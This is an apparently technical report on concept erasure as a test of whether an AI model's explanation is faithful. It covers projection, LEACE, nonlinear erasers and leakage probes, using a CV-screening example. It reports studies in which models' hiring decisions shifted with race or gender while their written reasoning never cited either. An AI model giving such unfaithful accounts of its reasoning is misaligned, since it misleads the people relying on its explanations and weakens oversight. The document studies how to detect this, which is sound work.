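# Hidden proxies and incomplete concept erasure in tests of whether an explanation is faithful

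## The erasure test and the argument behind it

An erasure test checks whether an explanation of an AI model's output is true. Such explanations usually name concepts, which are labelled properties of the input such as a person's gender or a word's part of speech, and describe whether they affected the answer. The tester removes one concept from the numbers the model computes on its way to an answer, lets the model finish, and compares the result with the original answer. A change suggests that the concept mattered, and no change suggests that it didn't. An unchanged answer is misleading when the model can still get the same information from something that remains after the removal, called a hidden proxy.

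Suppose an employer uses a language model to screen CVs. For each CV, the model outputs a yes or no to an interview, with a short explanation. One candidate gets a no, and the explanation is that she had too little experience and that her gender played no part. The employer wants to know whether this explanation is true.

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) gave several models real résumés that differed only in signals of race and gender. In one scenario, Claude 4 Sonnet's interview rate was 10–11% higher for Black and for female candidates. Changing only the demographic signal flipped the model's decision on 63 résumés, and its written reasoning mentioned race or gender in none of those cases. The employer also can't infer a model's bias from how older models behaved, because *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), an audit of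 fourteen language models, found that the direction of hiring bias has reversed between model generations.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) drew this distinction in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* because researchers often confused the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation. If the explanation is convincing but unfaithful, the judge acts on reasons that played no part in the prediction, which may be worse than having no explanation.

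Jacovi and Goldberg argue that reading an explanation closely cannot establish whether it is faithful, because anyone who could see that it matched the model would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. Better decisions by users are also weak evidence of faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would come to trust the better-looking highlights and their results would improve, although the highlights show nothing about how the model works. So the evidence has to come from the model itself. They also ask for degrees of faithfulness instead of a yes or no, since any explanation simpler than the model leaves something out.

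More recent definitions of faithfulness emphasize causes. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as faithful if it identifies all the causally important factors and correctly describes how they combine. The paper examines chain-of-thought, the step-by-step reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, and estimates that 21.7% of 1,000 recent papers on the topic made central claims that depend on this reasoning being faithful.

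According to Luo, Nahian and colleagues (2026) in *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time*, an explanation can fail by leaving out a factor that influenced the answer or by citing one that did not. The screener's explanation leaves out such a factor if gender affected the decision. It would have the second fault if it had cited gender for a decision that would have been the same without it.

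The most direct check is to edit the input. In *Walk the Talk?*, Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-3.5 which of two candidates, a man and a woman, was better qualified to be a nurse. It chose the woman in 74 of 100 trials. When they swapped only the genders, it chose the other candidate, now the woman, 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, skills and traits, but never gender.

That works well when only a few words indicate gender. On a real résumé the cues are spread across names, pronouns, clubs and colleges, and an editor has to find them all. Karvonen and Marks added a single line about membership of a college's alumni network to anonymised résumés. Models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory. An erasure test intervenes later, after the model has turned such cues into numbers.

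### The test in four steps

A language model processes text in layers. At each layer it holds a vector, a list of often thousands of numbers, for every token (a word or piece of a word). This vector, called the representation, can be pictured as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A concept often corresponds to a direction in that space. If the concept is gender, for example, the points for women's CVs lie, on average, further along the direction than the points for men's. Researchers usually find the direction by subtracting one group's average representation from the other's.

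A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to predict a concept from representations. If a probe can predict gender from the screener's representations, they contain information about gender, but the screener may not use it. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, call this perhaps the most important concern about probing. For example, a model might carry a candidate's gender only so that it can write "she" in the covering note. In this report, a reader is anything that takes a representation as input and may extract a concept from it, such as a probe or the later layers of the model.

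An eraser is a function that changes representations so that some class of readers can no longer predict the concept. For a single direction *u*, scaled to length one, the simplest eraser subtracts from a representation *r* its component along *u*:

g(r) = r − (r · u) u

In two dimensions, with *u* = (1, 0), a woman's CV at (3, 5) and a man's at (−1, 5) both end up at (0, 5), so no reader can tell them apart. Karvonen and Marks used a gentler version that sets each representation's component along *u* to the midpoint between the two groups instead of to zero, which would put both CVs at (1, 5). They applied it at every token and every layer.

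With these parts the test runs as follows.

1. Label the concept. The tester collects CVs whose gender label is known and records the model's representations of them at a chosen layer.
2. Fit the eraser to those representations. The most common standard is linear guardedness, under which no linear reader does better than one that ignores the representation.
3. Run the model on erased representations. The tester feeds in CVs, replaces each representation *r* with *g(r)*, and lets the later layers carry on from there. The model is frozen, meaning that its weights stay fixed, because retraining would produce a different model that might rely on different things.
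4. Compare the outputs with and without erasure.

If *B* stands for the layers after the eraser, the test compares *B(r)* with *B(g(r))*, here two probabilities of answering yes. It is safer to take the absolute difference for each CV before averaging. If erasure raises every man's chance by five points and lowers every woman's by five, the signed differences average to zero over equal numbers of men and women, even though gender influenced every decision.

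### Three premises

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) stated in *Amnesic Probing* that if a model uses a property for a task, removing it should hurt performance, and that if removal has little or no effect, the property does not contribute much. Later faithfulness scores rely on similar reasoning. For instance, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding*, treat a near-zero change after switching off internal features as a possible sign that the model's reasoning is an after-the-fact rationalisation. The full argument needs three premises.

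- Premise 1: the eraser removed everything from which the model could infer the concept.
- Premise 2: the eraser removed nothing else that affects the output.
- Premise 3: nothing later in the model puts the concept back.
- Conclusion: the change in output measures how far the model relied on the concept.

The two possible verdicts do not lean on the same premises. Suppose the screener's answers stay as they were. To conclude that gender did not matter, the tester has to assume that gender was really absent from everything the later layers worked with, and that takes premises 1 and 3. Premise 2 hardly comes into it, since damage to other information would normally show up as a change. (Strictly, the damage could push a score up by exactly as much as the loss of gender pushed it down, but it would have to do so on one CV after another.)

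If the answers do change, and the eraser altered only information about gender, then gender caused the change, even if some trace of it survived. The trace would usually just make the measured effect too small. But an eraser that also blurred the candidate's work experience would change the answers of a screener that doesn't use gender at all, so the conclusion that gender mattered depends on premise 2. In one extreme case, Karvonen and Marks set the race and gender components to zero and the Gemma-3 models could no longer produce valid answers, presumably because the edit damaged more than information about race and gender.

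Elazar and colleagues call the two demands on the eraser completeness and selectivity. Completeness is how thoroughly an intervention removes or changes the target concept, and selectivity is how little it changes anything else. Premise 1 requires full completeness and premise 2 requires full selectivity, but it is hard to achieve both. Davies and Khakzar point out that a more powerful intervention may also do more collateral damage. Gender adds a difficulty that better technique cannot remove. If most of the nurses in the data are women, an eraser that removes everything from which gender could be inferred must also remove some information about profession, which a screener has every reason to use. Premises 1 and 2 therefore cannot both be fully true for a concept like this.

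Hidden proxies can invalidate the verdict "no change, so it did not matter." Premises 1 and 3 can fail in three ways.

Erasure can leave a nonlinear remnant, which is information about the concept that no linear classifier can use. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) erased gender from word vectors until a linear classifier's accuracy fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small neural network still recovered it 85.0% of the time.

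Premise 1 also fails if the eraser leaves a correlated feature, a different property of the input that tends to occur with the concept in the data. If more women than men have taken career breaks, a screener without access to gender can still put women at a disadvantage by giving lower scores to people who have taken breaks.

The remaining possibility is that a later layer restores the concept, which would contradict premise 3. For example, an eraser might remove gender from the last token of a CV at layer 10 but leave it in the candidate's first name, and layer 11 could then copy it back to the last token.

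In each case the screener keeps using gender or a proxy for it, so its answers barely change and a false explanation passes the test.

### Word vectors in 2019

The first well-known demonstration that erased gender could be recovered predates today's chatbots and used word embeddings, which are much simpler. An embedding assigns each word one fixed vector, which an algorithm learns from the words that appear near it in a large body of text. Bolukbasi, Chang and colleagues (2016), in *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, had already found a gender direction in an embedding trained on Google News, roughly the vector for "she" minus the vector for "he". The occupations furthest towards "she" were "homemaker", "nurse" and "receptionist", and those furthest towards "he" were "maestro" and "skipper". To remedy this, they used an early form of concept erasure, setting the component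 along the gender direction to zero for every word except those gendered by definition, such as "mother" and "brother".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested how much gender information remained in word vectors after the gender direction was removed. After excluding words that are gendered by definition, they took the 5,000 words with the strongest gender association in the original embedding, half male and half female. They trained a classifier that can draw curved boundaries (a support vector machine with an RBF kernel) on the vectors of 1,000 of these words, then had it predict the original gender association of the other 4,000. Guessing would score 50%. The classifier scored 98.25% on the original vectors and 88.88% on the vectors without the gender direction.

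A second method, GN-GloVe (Zhao et al., 2018), fared worse. It trains an embedding from scratch so that gender information collects in the last coordinate, which users can then drop. The classifier scored 96.53% on the GN-GloVe embedding, compared with 98.65% on an ordinary one.

Gonen and Goldberg also recovered the old grouping without labelled examples. They used a standard algorithm to sort the 1,000 words most strongly associated with gender into two clusters. After the gender direction was removed, the clusters still matched the words' original sides with 92.5% accuracy, compared with 99.9% before. Their explanation is that removing one direction out of hundreds barely changes the distances between most pairs of words. "Nurse" is no longer closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher", and a classifier can use those neighbours to infer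 its original side.

The classifier could draw curved boundaries, so its 88.88% accuracy does not show what form the surviving information took. A later comparison by Ravfogel and colleagues, on a different embedding, suggests that a linear classifier could have recovered much of it, because people had picked too few directions to remove and not the best ones. After they removed ten directions defined by pairs such as "woman" and "man", a linear classifier still recovered gender with 80.7% accuracy. When they instead removed ten directions that an algorithm had learned from the data, accuracy dropped to 54.4%.

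The 2019 result is a convincing test of premise 1, because the eraser did what its designers intended and gender could still be recovered. It was not a full erasure test, because no model made decisions from the erased vectors. Gonen and Goldberg did warn that a résumé classifier could learn to favour men from stereotyped cues without ever seeing gender. But their own classifier learned to find the remaining gender information from 1,000 labelled words. The later layers of a frozen screener are not trained on erased representations, and may or may not be able to use the information that a purpose-built classifier can.

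## What it means for a concept to be erased

Whether a concept has been erased depends on which predictors must be unable to recover it. Researchers use four standards, from weakest to strongest: projecting out one direction, linear guardedness, guardedness against a stated class of predictors, and full statistical independence.

A small example shows how they differ. Let *a* and *b* be independent features, each +1 or −1 with equal chance, and let the concept be their product, *c* = *ab*, which is +1 when *a* and *b* agree and −1 when they differ. The model's representation is the vector (*a*, *b*, *ab*), which has four possible values. The third coordinate is *c* itself, but the first two also determine *c* when used together. Someone who knows *a* but not *b* has a 50% chance of guessing *c*.

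### Projecting out one direction

Subtracting a representation's component along a direction *u* guarantees only that nothing is left along *u*. If *u* = (0, 0, 1), the subtraction sets the third coordinate to zero. But suppose the tester estimates the direction wrong, and *u* points halfway between the second and third coordinates. After the subtraction, the third coordinate minus the second equals 2*c* when *a* = −1 and 0 when *a* = 1, so a linear reader can still recover *c* for half of the inputs.

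Real representations have hundreds or thousands of coordinates, many of them correlated, and a tester has to estimate *u* from data. In *Null It Out*, Ravfogel and colleagues projected out the direction that a trained classifier had used to predict a concept. They found that a classifier trained afterwards could often still predict the concept, because several directions each captured part of it.

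### Linear guardedness

A linear reader computes a score by multiplying each coordinate of a representation by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. A loss function measures how bad that score is, given the true value of *c*. *LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) defines a representation as linearly guarding *c* if, for every convex loss, no linear reader has a lower average loss than the best constant score. A loss is convex if the loss at the average of two scores is never greater than the average of their losses. Squared error and cross-entropy, the usual loss for training classifiers, are both convex.

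Belrose and colleagues proved that a representation linearly guards a concept if and only if the average representation is the same for every value of the concept. In the example, the average is (0, 0, 1) when *c* = 1 and (0, 0, −1) when *c* = −1, so the original representation does not linearly guard *c*. Removing the third coordinate makes both averages (0, 0), so no linear reader can predict *c* better than a constant guess does.

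If inputs with *c* = 1 and inputs with *c* = −1 have the same average representation, no linear reader can do better than a constant score. Replacing a reader's scores within each group by the group's average score can't increase the average loss, because the loss is convex. Because the reader is linear, that average is the score it gives to the group's average representation. Both groups therefore get the same replacement score, which is a constant that does at least as well as the original reader.

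The proof of the converse starts from the best constant reader, whose weights are all zero. The slope of the cross-entropy loss with respect to the weights is proportional to the difference between the group averages. If the averages differ, the slope isn't zero, and a small step downhill gives a linear reader that has a lower loss than the constant one.

The theorem still allows several kinds of prediction. One is above-chance accuracy, because accuracy is not a convex loss. On (*a*, *b*), a linear reader that answers +1 when *a* + *b* is greater than 1, and −1 otherwise, is right on three of the four points, or 75% of the time. Its one mistake is at (−1, −1), where its score is lowest although *c* is +1. A convex loss penalises that mistake heavily enough to cancel the gains elsewhere. *Null It Out* had defined a concept as linearly guarded if no linear classifier can predict it more accurately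 than always guessing its most common value. The pair (*a*, *b*) therefore meets the newer definition of guarding but not the older one, and a tester who runs LEACE and then finds a linear probe above chance has not necessarily made a mistake. Above-chance ranking is also possible, as He, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, because two groups can have equal average scores even if a random member of one usually scores higher than a random member of the other.

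Linear guardedness of a whole dataset also doesn't guarantee that its subsets are guarded. Among inputs with *a* = 1, *c* equals *b*, so a linear classifier can predict *c* correctly for every input. Ravfogel and colleagues warned that a set of biographies could be guarded for gender overall while the gender of the nurses remained predictable. To catch such cases, *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) trains a separate probe within each class of the model's main task.

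The guarantee also does not automatically extend to new inputs, because the eraser computes its averages from a sample and they are equal only on that sample. He and colleagues add that a linear probe trained to its optimum on the same sample will score exactly at chance by construction, so this common check provides no evidence about other data.

Most importantly for erasure tests, a nonlinear reader may recover the concept completely. In the example, it can compute |*a* + *b*| − 1. The sum *a* + *b* is 2 or −2 when *a* and *b* agree and 0 when they differ, so the result is always *c*. Two ReLU neurons in one layer are enough to compute the absolute value, because |*s*| = max(0, *s*) + max(0, −*s*).

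### The LEACE formula

Many erasers make the group averages equal. Replacing every representation with zero would do it, but would leave the model nothing to work with. LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while moving the representations as little as possible, measured by the mean squared distance. Its formula is

g(r) = r − W⁺ P W (r − μ)

- *r* is the representation, and μ is the average of all representations.
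- *W* is a whitening matrix, which transforms the space so that the coordinates are uncorrelated and each has variance 1. If Σ is the covariance matrix of the representations and has an inverse, *W* is Σ^(−1/2).
- *P* is the orthogonal projection onto the whitened directions that are correlated with the concept. For a concept with two values there is only one such direction, the difference between the two group averages after whitening. In general, *P* projects onto the column space of *W*Σ_rc, where Σ_rc contains the covariance of each coordinate with each concept label.
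- *W*⁺ is the pseudoinverse of *W*, which undoes the whitening.

Read from right to left, the formula centres the representation, whitens it, picks out the part correlated with the concept, converts that part back to the original coordinates and subtracts it. In the example, the three coordinates already have mean 0 and variance 1 and are uncorrelated, so μ is zero and *W* changes nothing. *P* picks out the third coordinate, so LEACE turns (*a*, *b*, *ab*) into (*a*, *b*, 0).

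The whitening matters when coordinates are correlated. Suppose the third coordinate were *a* + *ab*. Projecting it out would give (*a*, *b*, 0), with an average squared change of 2. LEACE would give (*a*, *b*, *a*), with an average squared change of 1, because it removes only the part of the coordinate that is correlated with *c*. Belrose and colleagues use a similar example to show that orthogonal projections, which earlier methods relied on, usually make larger changes than necessary, which threatens premise 2.

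Earlier methods search for the directions to remove. *Null It Out* introduced iterative nullspace projection (INLP), which trains a linear classifier to predict the concept, projects out the classifier's direction, and trains a new classifier on what is left. It stops when a new classifier does no better than guessing the most common value. *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues, 2022) introduced R-LACE, which treats erasure as a game between a classifier trained to lower its loss and a projection trained to raise that loss by removing a fixed number of directions. Projections are hard to optimise over because a blend of two projections is usually not a projection, so R-LACE allows blends as well. The same paper proves that INLP can remove more directions than necessary. In linear regression, for instance, the direction that best predicts the concept also depends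 on correlations among the coordinates, so it generally differs from the one direction whose removal would be enough. When Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech from the language model BERT, INLP removed 360 dimensions and LEACE removed 17.

### An erasure test on the example

Suppose the layers after the eraser output a single number, and a positive output means yes. The output is the third coordinate plus 3(|*a* + *b*| − 1). The third coordinate and |*a* + *b*| − 1 both equal *c*, so the output is 4*c* and the model's decision depends only on *c*. A tester now applies LEACE.

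| Representation | *c* | Output before erasure | After LEACE | Output after erasure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | (1, 1, 0) | 0 + 3 = 3 |
| (1, −1, −1) | −1 | −1 − 3 = −4 | (1, −1, 0) | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| (−1, 1, −1) | −1 | −1 − 3 = −4 | (−1, 1, 0) | 0 − 3 = −3 |
| (−1, −1, 1) | 1 | 1 + 3 = 4 | (−1, −1, 0) | 0 + 3 = 3 |

An input with the opposite value of *c* always gets the opposite decision, but erasing *c* only shrinks every output by 25% and changes no decision. A tester who counts changed decisions would conclude that *c* played no part, and one who measures how much the outputs shrink would conclude that it played a minor part.

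The 25% reflects how the model divides its use of *c* between two routes. If the weights on the two terms were *p* and *q*, both positive, the measured effect would be *p*/(*p* + *q*). A model that ignored the third coordinate and used only the nonlinear route would show no effect. In each case the eraser has worked as designed, and a linear probe would confirm it. The example was built by hand, so it proves that such a failure is possible but not how often trained models have a second route like this.

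### Guardedness against a stated class of readers

The obvious remedy is to guard against more powerful readers. That requires a way to say how much a given class of readers can learn from a representation, and Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020) provided one in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. For a class of readers *V*, the V-information from the representation *r* to the concept *c* is

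I_V(r → c) = H_V(c) − H_V(c | r)

H_V(c | r) is the lowest average cross-entropy loss that readers in *V* can reach, or get arbitrarily close to, when they predict *c* from *r*:

H_V(c | r) = inf over f in V of E[−log₂ f(c | r)]

Here *f*(*c* | *r*) is the probability that the reader *f* assigns to the true value of *c*, and *E* is the average over inputs. H_V(c) is the lowest loss without access to *r*. The difference is the number of bits of information about *c* that readers in *V* can get from *r*. *V* must include readers that ignore *r* so that the difference is never negative.

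In the example, *c* is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so H_V(c) is 1 bit. Linear readers get the full bit from (*a*, *b*, *ab*) but nothing from the erased representation (*a*, *b*). A class that includes small neural networks gets the full bit from both, so the erasure guards *c* only against the linear readers.

Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (*Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, 2022) call a representation ε-guarded against *V* if its V-information is less than ε. A small ε does not ensure low accuracy. A classifier that gives the correct value a probability of 50.1% every time has almost the same loss as a coin flip, but is always right.

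Calculation on a representation can increase its V-information about a concept, but not its Shannon mutual information with the concept, which V-information equals when *V* contains every possible reader. This limit on mutual information is called the data processing inequality. Xu and colleagues give the example of intercepted messages in code, which contain the enemy's plans but are nearly useless to a reader who can't decrypt them. Decryption makes the plans readable without adding information in Shannon's sense. Similarly, a linear reader gets 0 bits from (*a*, *b*) and 1 bit from |*a* + *b*| − 1, which is calculated from the same two numbers.

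This is a problem for premise 1, because each layer of a language model performs such calculations. A concept that is linearly guarded at one layer may become linearly readable at the next. Elazar and colleagues found that probes on later layers of BERT sometimes predicted an erased property better than they should have, and cautioned that their eraser removed only linearly present information. Guardedness rules out any use of the concept only if *V* is at least as capable as the rest of the model. Belrose and colleagues attach this condition to their own argument for erasure, requiring that *V* be expressive enough relative to the model.

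A larger class *V* makes the standard harder to verify. Xu and colleagues prove a bound on the error in estimating V-information from a sample, and the bound grows with the complexity of *V*. For typical classes, the bound shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so halving it takes four times as much data.

Protecting a concept from one class of nonlinear readers also doesn't guarantee protection from another. In *Kernelized Concept Erasure*, Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues (2022) studied kernel readers, which compute a fixed set of nonlinear features, such as the products of pairs of coordinates, and then apply a linear reader to them. After linear erasure, a kernel reader could still predict gender from word and sentence representations with over 99% accuracy. The researchers then applied R-LACE to the nonlinear features. The resulting eraser protected gender from readers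 with the same kernel, but readers with other kernels recovered it.

The running example shows a further difficulty with this approach. A reader that uses squares and products has *a*², *b*² and *ab* as features, as well as *a* and *b*. The eraser should set *ab* to 0 and leave *a*² and *b*² at 1, but no pair of numbers has these features, because *ab* is 0 only if *a* or *b* is 0, and then *a*² or *b*² is 0 too. The later layers of a model need an actual vector as input, so Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues trained a neural network to produce vectors whose features are close to the desired ones. The guarantee for the features therefore holds only approximately for the vectors.

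Newer methods try to remove nonlinear dependence on the concept in general, without choosing one small set of features. In *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026) remove the concept gradually and measure how much useful information is lost in the process.

### Full statistical independence

The strongest standard requires the erased representation to be statistically independent of the concept. Knowing the representation doesn't change the probability of any value of the concept, and their mutual information is zero. No predictor of any kind can use the representation to do better than guessing the concept without it, and the data processing inequality extends this to every later layer that uses only this representation. Independence also implies the weaker standards. For instance, the group averages must be equal because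 the two groups have identical distributions.

An eraser could make a representation independent of a concept by deleting everything, so a useful definition must also require it to keep as much information as it can. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, call a representation perfectly nonlinearly guarded if it is independent of the concept and no other independent representation computed from the original retains more information about the original. To prove that an eraser reaches this standard, they assume that the original representation is made from the concept and a remainder independent of it, and that different combinations of the two always produce different representations. The proof also requires the eraser's output to be independent of the concept and, together with the concept, to be enough to reconstruct the original exactly.

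In the example, *a* can serve as the remainder. It is independent of *c*, and *b* equals *ac*, so *a* and *c* together determine all three coordinates. Keeping only *a* therefore achieves perfect nonlinear guardedness. It retains 1 of the original 2 bits, and by the theorem, no representation independent of *c* can retain more. Keeping only *b* would work equally well, but keeping both would reveal *c*.

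Requiring independence can therefore make erasure less selective. Here the eraser must remove *b*, although *b* alone contains no information about *c*. If the model also used *b* for a legitimate purpose, the erasure would violate premise 2.

Practical methods only approximate independence, so they can fail a weaker standard that true independence would satisfy. In *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025) train a projection to make the groups' distributions as similar as possible. Because their training objective doesn't force the groups' averages to be equal, a linear classifier might still detect the concept. They therefore apply a version of LEACE first.

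A concept can also be independent of each token's representation but not of all of them together. Suppose one token's representation contains only *a* and another's contains only *b*. Each is independent of *c*, but a language model's attention layers combine information from different tokens, so a later layer with access to both could compute *c*. The test is sound only if the concept is independent of everything the later layers receive, taken jointly.

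### When only a linear classifier follows the eraser

Linear guardedness is not always sufficient, even when the eraser is placed directly before a linear output layer. *Null It Out* argued that, in a classifier, a linear last layer with guarded inputs could not use the concept. Elazar and colleagues' first experiments used the same setup, erasing grammatical properties just before BERT's word-prediction layer. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell showed that the argument holds under certain assumptions for a classifier with two possible answers, but can fail completely for one with more.

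Their theorem for classifiers with two possible answers concerns thresholded linear readers, which output one of two fixed probabilities depending on whether a linear score is above or below a threshold. If the erased representation is ε-guarded against all such readers, then the classifier's answer is ε-guarded against them too. The proof uses the fact that a reader can only repeat, reverse or ignore a yes-or-no answer. In each case, the classifier and the reader together are equivalent to a single thresholded linear reader of the erased representation, which the assumption already covers.

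Equal group averages don't satisfy this assumption. For example, a classifier on (*a*, *b*) could answer yes when *a* + *b* is greater than 1. Then *c* is +1 for every yes and −1 for two out of three noes. The answer carries about 0.31 bits of information about *c*, out of a possible 1, even though LEACE has worked exactly as intended.

A companion result uses accuracy instead. Suppose the two values of the concept are equally common and no linear reader beats guessing by as much as ε. Then the gap between the two groups in the classifier's share of yes answers, plus the gap in its share of no answers, is at most 4ε. In the example, linear readers beat guessing by 25 percentage points, so the bound allows a total difference of about 1. The classifier reaches this limit because it answers yes for half of the inputs with *c* = 1 and for none of those with *c* = −1. The protection for a classifier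 with two answers therefore depends on the measured accuracy of the best linear reader.

With more than two answers, a classifier usually computes one linear score, called a logit, for each answer. A softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their sum. Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell place the data in four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane, so that opposite quadrants have the same value of the concept. The four points of (*a*, *b*) are exactly such a case. The classifier has one answer per quadrant, with these weights:

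- answer 1: α(1, 1)
- answer 2: α(−1, 1)
- answer 3: α(−1, −1)
- answer 4: α(1, −1)

The number α controls how confident the classifier is. At the point (1, 1), the logits are 2α, 0, −2α and 0. With α = 3, softmax gives answer 1 a probability of about 99.5%, and by symmetry each of the other points gets its own answer with the same confidence. Answers 1 and 3 mean that *c* is +1, and answers 2 and 4 mean that it is −1, so the answer reveals the concept.

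No individual logit helps a linear classifier predict *c*, because each is a linear function of a guarded representation and has the same average for both values of *c*. The boundary between any two answers is also a straight line. The nonlinearity comes from comparing several logits at once, which divides the plane into regions that no single line could separate into the right two groups.

The general theorem covers any data that linear boundaries divide into regions, provided that the concept has a single value within each region. For such data, even if the representation is linearly guarded, there is a softmax classifier whose predictions contain arbitrarily close to the full bit of information about the concept.

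Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell also tested this on BERT's representations of short biographies. They erased gender with R-LACE until linear classifiers were less than 2 percentage points more accurate than guessing the more common gender. They then trained a softmax classifier solely to produce answers that revealed gender. With 4 to 8 possible answers, it recovered almost all of the gender information. Two-answer classifiers trained for the same purpose recovered some, because R-LACE's protection did not generalise perfectly to new data. Two-answer classifiers trained to predict professions revealed much less. A softmax layer could therefore still use the gender information, but one trained for an ordinary task might not.

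A language model's output layer is a softmax classifier with one class for each token in its vocabulary, typically tens of thousands. If four of those tokens had the weights in the construction, the model's choice of token would still depend on *c* after LEACE had erased it from the final representation. A null result at the last layer therefore can't be justified by claiming that everything after the eraser is linear.

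When a screener may answer only yes or no, its answer depends on the difference between two logits, which is a linear score. If LEACE is applied directly before the output layer, the average score is the same for men and women in the sample, but the share of candidates above the threshold can still differ between the two groups. If LEACE is applied at layer 10 instead, the guarantee of equal averages does not extend to the final logits, because the layers in between can combine the remaining information in nonlinear ways.

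## Concept information that survives in nonlinear form

LEACE makes the average representation the same for every value of a concept, but a model's later layers can use much more than averages. To estimate how much concept information an eraser leaves for these layers, researchers train a new nonlinear probe on the erased representations. They define leakage as the probe's accuracy minus the accuracy of always predicting the most common label.

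### Leakage in thirteen language models

Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, compared erasers on 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased three concepts from each model's middle-layer representations: sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), the gender of the person in a short biography, and the safety of a response. After fitting each eraser on 7,200 examples, they trained a new two-layer neural network to predict the concept from the erased representations and scored it on 2,400 other examples.

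On average, LEACE left 18 to 19 percentage points of leakage, INLP 14 to 16, and IGBP, a nonlinear eraser, 9 to 12. The exact figures depend on how much damage to other information the researchers allowed, and on whether a score below the majority share counts as negative leakage. Leakage was lower for images. The same three erasers left 4 to 7 points when the researchers used them to erase 40 facial attributes from the representations of CLIP, an image model.

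The probe's average accuracy over the 13 language models differs by concept. CovMatch is an extra linear step after LEACE, and MANCE++ is the study's strongest eraser.

| Concept | Majority share | After LEACE | After LEACE and CovMatch | After MANCE++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 56.0% | 69.3% | 56.3% | 56.0% |
| Gender | 53.9% | 74.3% | 68.7% | 53.9% |
| Safety | 51.0% | 73.2% | 62.5% | 51.2% |

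Linear projections are nearly enough to erase sycophancy information, but LEACE alone is not. In Mistral-7B, the probe still predicted sycophancy with 92.0% accuracy after LEACE, compared with a majority share of 55.1%. The two groups had the same average representation but different spreads. For example, if one group's values along some direction are all close to 0 and the other group's are close to 3 or −3, both groups can average 0, but squaring the values separates them. CovMatch projects out the two directions in which the groups' variances differ most, which reduced the probe's accuracy on Mistral-7B to exactly the majority share. INLP, which removes many directions one after another, left accuracy only 0.3 points above that share.

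The same methods left much of the gender information in place. In Mistral-7B, LEACE left 31.2 points of leakage, LEACE with CovMatch left 27.6, and INLP left 29.5. Most of the remaining gender information was therefore neither in the averages nor in the largest differences in variance. In the earlier (*a*, *b*, *ab*) example, *a* and *b* rise together in one group and move in opposite directions in the other, and CovMatch would have removed that difference. Gender in a real model can evidently take more complicated forms than this.

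### Erasing with nonlinear probes

IGBP, which *Shielded Representations* (Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov, 2023) introduced, adapts INLP's loop to nonlinear probes. It trains a network *f* whose output is positive for one value of the concept and negative for the other. It then moves each representation *r* to a point where *f* should be undecided:

r − f(r) ∇f(r) / ‖∇f(r)‖²

The gradient ∇*f*(*r*) is the direction in which *f* increases fastest at *r*. If *f* is linear, the gradient is the same everywhere and the formula becomes the projection that INLP uses. If *f* is a neural network, each representation moves in its own direction, so the procedure can preserve more of the other information than removing one direction from every representation would. But each round neutralises only one probe, and a new probe may detect a different signal.

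MANCE runs a similar loop for 60 rounds, with tighter limits on each move. For every representation, it looks up the nearest unedited representations and finds the directions in which they vary. It keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions, and moves the representation by at most a tenth of the average distance to its neighbours. The reasoning is that natural representations occupy a small, curved part of the space, and that leaving it is likely to garble other information. Every eighth round, MANCE trains a new probe to detect signals the previous one missed.

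MANCE++ applies LEACE and CovMatch before this loop. To measure damage, Avitan and colleagues tracked how well a probe could still predict a second property, such as profession when they erased gender. When they allowed a loss of 1 point on that property, MANCE++ left 1.6 points of leakage on average, and when they allowed 3 points or more, it left about zero. A version that followed the full gradient, without the restriction to natural directions, left 6 to 10 points.

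### What a low probe score can mean

Avitan and colleagues caution that these scores come from one kind of probe and do not guarantee that the concept is unrecoverable. In their own results for Gemma-3-12B, the probe predicted gender with 53.9% accuracy after LEACE, exactly the majority share, but with 60.6% accuracy after LEACE and CovMatch. CovMatch only projects out directions, and a two-layer network could do the same projection in its first layer. Any gender information that the probe found after CovMatch was therefore already available after LEACE alone, but the first probe had failed to learn it.

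The near-zero averages for MANCE++ may also be slightly too low. For erasers that work in rounds, the study reports the round with the least leakage on the test examples, so random variation favours a low score. LEACE produces a single result, so there are no rounds to choose from. The probe that measured leakage also had 128 hidden units instead of the 512 in the probes MANCE trained during erasure, and at most 200 training steps instead of 800.

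Simai and colleagues warn that weak probes underestimate leakage. They use probes with five hidden layers, train each one three times, and take the highest accuracy. Their own eraser reduced these probes' accuracy at predicting gender from BERT's representations of biographies to about 56%, compared with 53.7% for always guessing "male". On LLaMA's representations, the probes were still about 63% accurate after erasure.

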